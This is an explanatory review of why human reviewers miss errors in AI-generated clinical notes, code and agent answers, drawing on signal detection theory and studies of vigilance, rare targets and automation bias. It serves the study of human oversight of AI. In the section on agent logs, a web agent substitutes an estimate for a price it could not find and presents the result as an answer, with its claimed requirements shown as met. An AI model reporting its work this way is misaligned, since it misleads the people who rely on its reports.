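# Why expert reviewers miss AI errors: attention, trust, personality and training

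## What it takes to catch an AI error, and how catching is measured

People in many professions now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, to write first drafts. In medicine the most familiar example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The health service in England uses 27 different scribes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026). In Australia, 40% of respondents to a November 2025 survey of general practitioners said they used one regularly, according to Gefen's *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (2026). The drafts contain errors, so a person, the reviewer, usually checks them before they are used. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings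 (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, 2024). Reviewers still miss many errors. Researchers have proposed reasons including lapses of attention, misplaced trust, fluent wording and gaps in training, but testing any of them requires first defining what a reviewer does and how to score it.

Suppose an AI-drafted visit note reads well and is accurate except for one line, which says the patient has diabetes when he does not. The clinician reads the whole note, notices nothing wrong and signs it. The signing is hypothetical, but *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists the false diabetes entry among the errors that physicians at the University of California, Davis, found in AI drafts during a two-month pilot in 2024. The physician who caught it was filling in a survey that asked about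 errors, an easier setting for catching one than the end of a busy clinic.

### Five steps, and a miss at any of them

To catch the diabetes line, the clinician has to read it and doubt it. She then has to check it against something, perhaps the medication list, a recording or her own memory of the visit. She has to decide that the line is wrong, and not, say, that the patient has a diagnosis she had forgotten. Then she has to correct the note.

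Each of these steps can fail by itself. She may skip from the presenting complaint to the plan without reading the line between them. She may read the line but find it unremarkable because the patient is the age and build of many people with diabetes. She may have a slight doubt but, because the old results are several clicks away, rely on the draft instead of searching, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Or she may open the results, see one raised glucose reading from two years ago, and wrongly conclude that the draft is right.

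A reviewer can look, doubt and decide correctly, yet still fail at the last step. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI tool that summarises incoming documents had produced a record with type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a hospital address in "Health City". According to a health service representative, the staff member reviewing the summary spotted the mistake and began to fix it, but was distracted and saved the original version, so the false diagnosis entered the record.

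The steps are not always separate. A doctor who has known the patient for ten years may see "diabetes" and know at once that it is wrong, without a separate check. A very suspicious reviewer may check every line without doubting any in particular. Distinguishing the steps is still useful because failures at different steps need different remedies. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might help someone who reads without doubting, but it won't help someone who saved the wrong file.

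The signed note gives almost no clue to which step failed, and editing records are only slightly better. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians in the Davis pilot left 14.9% of notes completely unedited, based on the software vendor's figures for 960 notes. That figure doesn't distinguish physicians who never read the draft from those who carefully read a correct draft and had nothing to change. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a doctor checked the note either, since a doctor can rewrite the style of a paragraph and leave its false diagnosis in place. Australian guidance quoted in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) makes the clinician responsible for the note's accuracy, but knowing who is responsible doesn't explain why an error was missed.

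Even the person who sent a document may be unable to work out how an error got into it. Gefen describes an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, who read in a letter from her urologist that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never done. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She thought the error probably came from dictation or transcription, but could not determine how it happened.

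### Added, altered and left-out content

Drafts go wrong by adding, altering or leaving out content. The Next Web gives an example of each, drawing on a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One scribe added an instruction, recording that a doctor told a patient to continue their Prozac when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug. Another altered a test result by dropping one word, so that "null demyelination" became "demyelination", a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. And one summary omitted a consultant's advice that a patient get their migraine drug on repeat prescription.

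A reviewer can notice added or altered content, such as "continue Prozac", because it appears in the note. The missing prescription leaves no text to question, so the reviewer has to remember or work out what the note should contain and then search for each item. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the example of a draft that omitted breathlessness the patient had mentioned. The next clinician to read the note may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

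Despite this argument, it is uncertain how much harder omissions are for people to catch in practice than added content. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to highlight important source content that was missing from AI summaries. The setting was favourable because the clinicians had the source in front of them and knew they were looking for omissions. In the 38 reviews without software assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. But there were only three readers, and a language model had supplied the list of true omissions. When two clinicians independently labelled omissions in a sample of visit notes, their agreement was only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the omissions counted as missed therefore probably reflect disagreement about what belonged in the summary. The experiment also gave no matching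 figure for added content, so it cannot show that omissions are harder to catch.

Language models show the clearest contrast between catching added or altered content and catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fault and had language models score both. Across eight model setups, the faulty note got the lower score at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when content was left out, where 0.50 is chance. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because it then had specific items to search for. Whether human reviewers show the same gap is an open question, but Fox and colleagues conclude that it looks characteristic of machine judges. They cite an earlier experiment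 with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as plain factual errors.

### Checking against a record and checking against knowledge

A visit note has, at least in principle, a record behind it. The consultation took place, and a recording of it would settle whether anybody mentioned diabetes. Advice is different. Suppose a model reads the same consultation and suggests, with reasons, that the patient's tiredness comes from an underactive thyroid. No transcript can show that this is wrong. The reviewer has to know enough medicine to see the flaw, or look the matter up, or order a blood test and wait. Her knowledge is what makes her doubt the suggestion and also what she checks it against, so one gap in it can defeat two steps at once. (Program code falls somewhere between: a programmer can run it, but only on the cases she thinks to try.)

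Reviewers can also lack a reliable record to check a note against. With most scribes, according to *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), software turns speech into a transcript, a language model turns the transcript into a draft, and the clinician reviews and approves the draft. Some products automatically delete both the audio and the transcript for privacy. The clinician then has only her memory to check the note against, and a colleague covering for her has nothing. If the transcript is kept, it may contain the error too. In one test of speech recognition on orthodontic records, an instruction to wear a facemask for a minimum of 16 hours a day was transcribed as a minimum of ten minutes. A draft based on that transcript would repeat the error, so a reviewer who compared the two would not find it.

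A study in which people check a summary against its source text mostly measures how well they search and compare, while one in which they judge a suggested diagnosis mostly measures what they know and how much they defer to the AI. Results from one kind of study may not apply to the other.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

To score a reviewer, researchers need to know which drafts are wrong, which is hard to establish for real drafts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to verify suspected errors in the notes of three commercial scribes. When they changed only the instruction to the models, the share of suspected errors that the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A reviewer's catch rate on a list of errors confirmed this way would depend heavily on who drew up the list. Researchers therefore often add known errors, called seeded errors, to the output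 so that they know what there is to find.

Suppose, then, that 100 drafts go to two reviewers, and that 20 of the drafts contain a seeded error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged (hits) | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong drafts passed (misses) | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right drafts flagged (false alarms) | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Right drafts passed | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
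| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.53 | about 1.37 |

B catches more errors than A but also objects to three times as many good drafts, so hit rate alone doesn't show who is the better reviewer. Someone who flagged all 100 drafts would have a perfect hit rate and no skill. Plain accuracy is no better as a guide. A judges 84 drafts correctly and B 72, but someone who approved every draft unread would get 80 right and score higher than B.

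Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by separating how well a person can tell wrong from right from how ready they are to object. It assumes that each draft leaves the reviewer with some strength of impression that something is wrong. Wrong drafts leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. If the impressions from right drafts form one bell curve and those from wrong drafts another of equal width, then sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, the definition that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of draft apart at all. The formula is

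d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. The same calculation gives 1.37 for B. If A became as quick to object as B, with false alarms on 30% of right drafts, A's sensitivity would yield about 17 hits where B has 16.

That difference is small, and with only 20 wrong drafts it could easily be due to chance (the standard error of each d′ is roughly 0.35). The two reviewers differ mainly in their response criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before flagging. One common measure of it is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, so that 0 marks the point midway between the curves. A scores about +0.51, which means A needs fairly strong evidence before flagging, while B scores about −0.16 and flags on rather little.

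Neither criterion is right in itself. Moving from A to B catches four more errors at the price of sixteen more false alarms, which is a good bargain only if a miss does more than four times the harm of a false alarm. For a misplaced comma that would be absurd. For a drug allergy it is obviously worth it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, state the general rule. A reviewer should flag a draft when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one, where

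β* = (share of right drafts ÷ share of wrong drafts) × (stakes on a right draft ÷ stakes on a wrong draft).

The stakes on a wrong draft are the value of catching the error plus the harm of missing it, and the stakes on a right draft are the value of passing it plus the harm of a false alarm. With 80 right drafts, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, the best threshold, β*, is 4. A and B use thresholds of about 2.2 and 0.8, so both would be objecting too readily. If the stakes on a wrong draft are five times as high, β* falls to 0.8, which makes B's threshold almost exactly right and means A is letting too many errors through. On this account, reviewers rely too much on AI when they require more evidence of error than the stakes justify before they object.

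The rule explains why Peh and colleagues want tests of checking to include statements that are true but surprising alongside the errors. A test that counts only the errors caught rewards reviewers who flag everything. Langer and colleagues propose the same approach for people who supervise AI and need to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used it, in which participants validated information that an AI had extracted. Both the information participants received before the task and the design of the display changed how well they detected errors.

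The z-score of a rate of 0 or 1 is infinite, so a reviewer who catches all 20 errors has no d′ until the researcher applies a small correction, such as adding half a case to each count. Scoring whole drafts can also overstate a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who flags the diabetes note because she dislikes its wording of the family history gets a hit without having seen the error, unless the experiment requires her to point it out. The score also normally covers only the decision to flag a draft, so the London staff member who spotted the false mention of diabetes and then saved the wrong version would still get a hit.

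### The overreliance rate and the no-AI baseline

Many experiments report a simpler number, the overreliance rate, which is the share of wrong AI recommendations that a person follows. If passing a draft counts as following it, A's rate is 8 of 20, or 0.40, and B's is 0.20. In this setting, the overreliance rate is 1 minus the hit rate. Like the hit rate, it doesn't count correct recommendations that a person rejects, so someone who rejects everything the AI offers gets a perfect score of 0.

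The word "overreliance" implies that the AI caused the person's error, but the overreliance rate alone cannot establish that. Suppose doctors with AI advice give the AI's wrong answer in 40% of the cases where it errs. If similar doctors without AI give that same wrong answer in 5% of those cases, the advice accounts for most of the errors. If they give it in 35%, the cases are hard, and most of the errors would have occurred anyway. Researchers can only tell these situations apart by including a group that works on the same cases without AI.

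*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small audit of real discharge notes, reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. More often than not, then, it would be unfair to blame such an omission on a reviewer's reliance on AI, and the item may not have mattered much. The audit also found one piece of added content, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it. The sixth probably would not have invented a splint when writing from a blank page, so the draft is the likely cause, but one error and one miss are too few to estimate how often this happens.

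A comparison group can also reveal a drawback that accompanies a benefit. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by AI and some by physicians. The AI drafts needed less editing, and senior doctors rated the edited versions equal in overall quality. But they judged that the edited AI summaries contained more made-up or garbled content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of these errors were minor, and the senior doctors attributed many of them to awkward language and events in the wrong order. Without the physician-written summaries, the study could not have shown whether the edited AI summaries contained more of these errors than usual.

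## Attention: rare errors, long sessions and looking without seeing

When a clinician signs a note that contains a false diagnosis of diabetes, "she wasn't paying attention" is too vague an explanation to test, because it could mean at least three different failures. In a vigilance decrement, people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, so she could miss the diagnosis because it is in her thirtieth note of the afternoon. In the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so she could miss it in her first note of the day if the last fifty drafts were all correct. In inattentional blindness, people fail to notice something in plain view while attending to something else, so she could read past the diagnosis because she is checking the drug doses. A break might fix a vigilance decrement, but it wouldn't fix the other two failures, because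 it would not make errors more common or draw her attention away from the doses.

### Long sessions

Research on vigilance grew out of wartime radar work, in which operators watched a nearly blank screen for signals that rarely appeared. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job with a clock task, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in steps and reported when it occasionally skipped one. In tasks like this, people miss more signals as the session goes on.

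Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, tested a busier version. Dots moved along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most turned away in time, and participants had to press a button when one didn't. In one condition, half of the dots that participants were watching failed to turn, and in the other only 6% did. When these failures to turn were frequent, the miss rate fell from 29% in the first block of trials to about 17%. When they were rare, it rose from 40% to 76% by the last block. Each block contained only two of the rare targets, so the 76% is a rough figure, but the miss rate climbed throughout the session. Both conditions lasted about 30 minutes, so tiredness alone can't explain the difference.

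Researchers disagree about why attention declines during long periods of monitoring. The depletion theory holds that sustained watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, so the decline should be worst on demanding tasks. The mind-wandering theory holds that people stop applying resources they still have because the task is dull, so the decline should be worst on monotonous tasks. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence for both. Several studies have found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding, which fits the depletion theory. But people's minds wander more on easy, familiar and long tasks, and in one flight-simulator experiment pilots drifted into unrelated thoughts more often when a higher level of automation left them with nothing to do. Gouraud and colleagues argue that theories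 of vigilance do not explain that drift.

The moving-dots results don't show whether attention lapses because of depletion or mind wandering, since waiting for a rare event is both tiring and boring. Anyone organising review work would have reason to shorten the sessions if the cause were depletion, but to give the reviewer more to do if it were mind wandering.

### Rare errors

Anyone who looked away from Mackworth's dial during a double step missed it, but a reviewer can look at a draft note for as long as she likes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, and medical screening, where the image stays visible until the expert moves on.

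People miss rare targets even when they can look at each image for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One reason is that people who have found nothing in image after image inspect less of the next one before answering "absent". *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* connects this with eye-tracking studies of radiologists, in which more than a third of missed cancers lay in areas that the radiologist had never looked at directly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some of the effect to habit, because people who answer "absent" nearly every time may start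 to press the button before they have finished looking. A clinician who clicks "sign" dozens of times a day could presumably acquire the same habit.

Volunteers may not care much about simulated luggage, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, they gradually added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, keeping the share of cancers at about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The study rated most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic as difficult, but all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

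Evans and colleagues acknowledge an unavoidable weakness in the comparison, which is that the clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is fair, but a working day also has interruptions that a laboratory session lacks. The false-alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which together with the miss rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and 1.8 respectively. The radiologists may therefore have been slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, perhaps because of interruptions, as well as less willing to flag a case. With only 50 cancers, though, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

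Across the wider literature, rare targets almost entirely affect the response criterion, which is how much evidence observers need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers needed far more evidence to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80). Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, measured by d′, differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so publication bias may have inflated the average shift.

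### Why rarity alone raises misses

A perfectly rational reviewer would shift her criterion too. Suppose that a share p of drafts is wrong, and that only misses and false alarms cost anything. The threshold for flagging that Peh and colleagues give then simplifies to

β* = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

As errors become rarer, a reviewer should demand more evidence before flagging one. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with flying saucers, which are so rare that a doubtful sighting is probably something else.

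To turn this threshold into a hit rate, take the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, with their centres d′ apart. At the midpoint between them, an impression is equally likely to come from a right or a wrong draft. Above the midpoint the odds rise exponentially, and they reach β* at a distance of ln β* ÷ d′. It follows that

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β*/d′)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β*/d′),

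where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm. If 20% of drafts are wrong, β* is 4 × 0.1, or 0.4, so the reviewer flags on slight suspicion and catches about 91% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, β* rises to 49 × 0.1, or 4.9, and she catches about 38%. The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 drafts at five error rates.

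| Share of drafts that are wrong | β* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Wrong drafts she passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 91% | 44% | 200 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 79% | 25% | 100 | 21 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 63% | 12% | 50 | 19 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 38% | 4% | 20 | 12 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 22% | 1% | 10 | 8 |

The reviewer in this calculation is not tired, careless or too trusting. Her eyesight and medical knowledge are the same in every row, and she always makes the choice that does the least harm overall. Her catch rate still falls from 91% of errors with a poor model to 22% with a good one.

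More surprisingly, the last column shows that when the model's error rate halves from 20% to 10%, slightly more wrong drafts get through, 21 instead of 17. A tenfold improvement, from 20% to 2%, cuts the number only from 17 to 12. Most of the benefit of the better model is a drop in false alarms, from about 356 to 34 per 1,000 drafts. This helps reviewers, but a hospital would not see a tenfold fall in errors in its signed notes.

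The result depends heavily on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If a miss did a hundred times the harm, the reviewer would catch 89% of errors even at an error rate of 2%, but she would also flag 39% of the good drafts. In practice, a false alarm usually takes up the reviewer's time, while a miss harms the patient, so a busy reviewer might set her criterion higher than the patient would want. The calculation also holds d′ fixed. If better models get rid of crude errors first and leave subtle ones, d′ will fall as well, and the hit rate will drop faster than in the table.

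### Better models and the errors they still make

The derivation predicts that a more accurate model's remaining errors will be harder to catch. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly, though with a simulated image detector and online volunteers. The volunteers searched cloudy images for a perfect T among shapes resembling an L. A supposed AI drew a box round each T it "found", and the researchers set its accuracy between 50% and 95%.

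Sometimes the box surrounded an L and the image contained no T. Catching this error took one look inside the box, and people who worked with the less accurate versions almost always caught it. With the 95% version they caught significantly fewer. That comparison rests on only two such images per person, and a follow-up with 587 volunteers gave a more complicated picture. When most of the AI's errors were Ts that it had failed to mark, people caught fewer of them at 90% accuracy than at 70%, as predicted. When most of its errors were boxes round the wrong letter, people caught *more* of them at 90%. In versions of the task where the AI made only one kind of error, its accuracy made no significant difference. The prediction therefore has some support, but less than the arithmetic might suggest. (Unmarked Ts were much harder to catch than misplaced boxes in almost every version, an echo of the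 problem with content that a draft leaves out.)

One reason for the uneven results may be that p in the formula is really the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, and feedback affects that estimate. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in criterion when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. People who are told hundreds of times that they were right to report nothing learn how rare targets are, but clinicians seldom get any feedback on the notes they sign.

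Rarity can have the opposite effect when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people without feedback began to count more borderline cases as targets when targets became scarce. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, again without feedback. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when the two kinds were equally common, but only 62% when 90% of the pictures were smooth. A simple prevalence effect would have made them worse at classifying the rare kind instead. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, gave the other answer to make their responses look more balanced. They reached that explanation by exploring the data afterwards, so it still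 needs its own test. If reviewers of AI drafts behaved the same way, they would raise more false alarms when errors were rare, but would not necessarily miss more errors.

### Looking without seeing

The prevalence effect concerns targets that people are looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe studied whether radiologists notice something they don't expect. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, but 83% of the radiologists did not see it.

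*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that each radiologist read five scans of 100 to 500 images, with about ten nodules per scan. The gorilla faded in and out over five consecutive images near a nodule. The 20 radiologists who didn't report it spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those images, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. For those 12, looking longer in the same way might not have helped. However, the gorilla was dark and nodules are bright, so a radiologist who ignored dark shapes was searching efficiently, and missing a gorilla doesn't harm a patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other experiments that used findings that matter, such as a large breast mass. The review also describes a related problem, in which radiologists who have noticed one abnormality become less likely to notice another. Similarly, a clinician who corrects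 a wrong dose in a draft could feel that she has now checked the note, and miss another error.

Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, looked for inattentional blindness in reading. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities, grade them and suggest what to do next. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For about half the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* telling the reader not to blink. For the rest, it was a normal eye examination finding, that the pupils were equal and reacted to light, in a description of the spine. Three quarters of the physicians who got the television quote remarked on it, but only 21.7% of those who got the eye finding did.

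The second figure probably understates how often physicians noticed the sentence about pupils. Kates and colleagues never asked directly about odd sentences, and a physician might see a harmless remark about pupils, take it for a clerical slip and not write it down. The gap between the two figures is still informative, because both sentences were equally out of place but only the one about pupils sounded like medicine. Errors in AI drafts usually resemble that sentence. For example, "type 2 diabetes" is an ordinary phrase in a medical note.

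### From displays to documents

There is direct evidence that physicians can miss a misplaced sentence in written material. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which readers understood less of a text, and reacted less to difficult passages, when their minds wandered. A reviewer in that state could look at every line of a draft and take in little of it.

Applying the findings on time and rarity to AI drafts is an extrapolation, because the experiments with dots, suitcases and mammograms had people watch or search images. None of them shows that a clinician catches a smaller share of errors in her thirtieth AI draft than in her first, or a smaller share when her AI scribe makes fewer. Both effects are plausible. But reading is self-paced, so a tiring reviewer can slow down, and a text gives her clues that a suitcase doesn't, such as a prescription for a disease that the patient supposedly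 doesn't have.

It is also unclear how to measure rarity in a document. A baggage screener makes one decision per suitcase, but a reviewer could judge a whole note or each statement in it. Suppose one AI note in five contains a single error, and each note makes 40 statements. If the reviewer judges whole notes, 20% of her cases are wrong, which puts her in the top row of the table above. If she judges each statement, 0.5% are wrong, which puts her below the bottom row. The theory doesn't specify which unit is right, and it may well differ between a person who skims for anything odd and a person who checks each line. A baggage screener also knows roughly what a knife looks like, whereas an error in a draft can be almost anything.

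### A coding agent's silent defects

Programming offers a closer test of how people check a language model's work, since researchers can measure whether the result is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they recognised their lapses only afterwards. One recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it".

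In the experiment, each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. Visible failures made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment that pointed to the problem. Silent defects passed the checks, as in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

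Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Inactivity doesn't explain these failures. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt to the point where it stopped:

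| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from people who checked without a specific suspicion. In the billing task, asking the agent to "check" its code might reveal nothing, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. The five people who produced such evidence and misread it are somewhat like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla, although they may simply not have known what the right output was. Knowledge seemed to matter, as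 the six beginners resolved 16.7% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57.1%.

Long sessions and rare errors explain little here either. Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, the reverse of a vigilance decrement. Silent defects were also common, appearing in a third of the tasks. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done, and several said this made them suspicious. Afterwards they aimed their checks and understood the results better, though they did not check more often (about 91% went beyond the automatic checks in both rounds). Practice may account for part of the improvement.

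Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to put people off their guard again. However, the 11 cases come from only six people. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after adjusting for this. Participants resolved about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure, so 12 of 24 is only a modest improvement, and 1 of 11 is the unusual result. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

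The researchers also recorded gaze, typing and bodily signals to look for signs that someone had stopped checking properly. Time spent and time not typing were the useful signs. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects that they caught and 5.8 on those that they missed. They also spent more of that time not typing, 62% against 43%, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A system that treated not typing as a sign of inattention would have tended to flag the successful attempts. Gaze was unreliable. Across all participants, successful attempts had fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute, but among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, successful attempts had more. Heart and breathing measures from a wristwatch did not distinguish between kinds of task or between success and failure. They mainly showed people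 calming down as the session went on.

### Reading an agent's log

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, but someone who sends an agent to find information on the web gets an answer and a log of the steps that led to it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

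In one task, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The log described the agent's steps, but participants complained that it was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

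The researchers then tried shorter displays. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a flowchart that shows the agent visiting the right website doesn't show whether it misread the page.

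In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with a new one that combined the list of requirements with the full log. Twelve new participants used each display to judge four answers, two right and two wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. With the new display, participants caught errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The new design may have caused the rise in misplaced confidence, because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was wrong.

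Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts in the log, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

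## Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. Some researchers treat complacency as a personal trait and measure it with questionnaires, but here the word refers to behaviour. Both ideas are older than language models and come from research on control rooms and cockpits.

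### From control rooms to clinics

By the early 1980s, computers did much of the routine work in process plants and on flight decks, while people watched them and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this was an impossible job. A company installs automatic control because it outperforms the operator, then asks the same operator to check it. If people's judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how they could tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

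The argument fits AI advice better than it fits a scribe's notes, because a doctor who was in the room usually knows what the patient said better than the scribe does.

Bainbridge also predicted that operators would stop monitoring a system properly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make them keep a log of its readings, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing them. Requiring a signature on every AI draft has the same weakness. She also cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

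*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names three ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is underreliance, as when staff switch off an alarm because it has given too many false warnings. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who must supervise it. Under this scheme, rejecting good advice is also a failure, but the overreliance rate does not count it.

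Researchers tended to study complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected experts and beginners, whether they worked alone or in teams, and training or instructions did not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. If they are right about competing tasks, an experiment where a doctor reviews one case at a time in a quiet room may show less complacency than a clinic would.

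*Augmentation or erosion?* describes how researchers later documented automation bias in medicine, for instance when wrong AI suggestions misled mammography readers. The review found no study that directly tested whether language models make the bias worse than older software did.

### Errors of omission and commission

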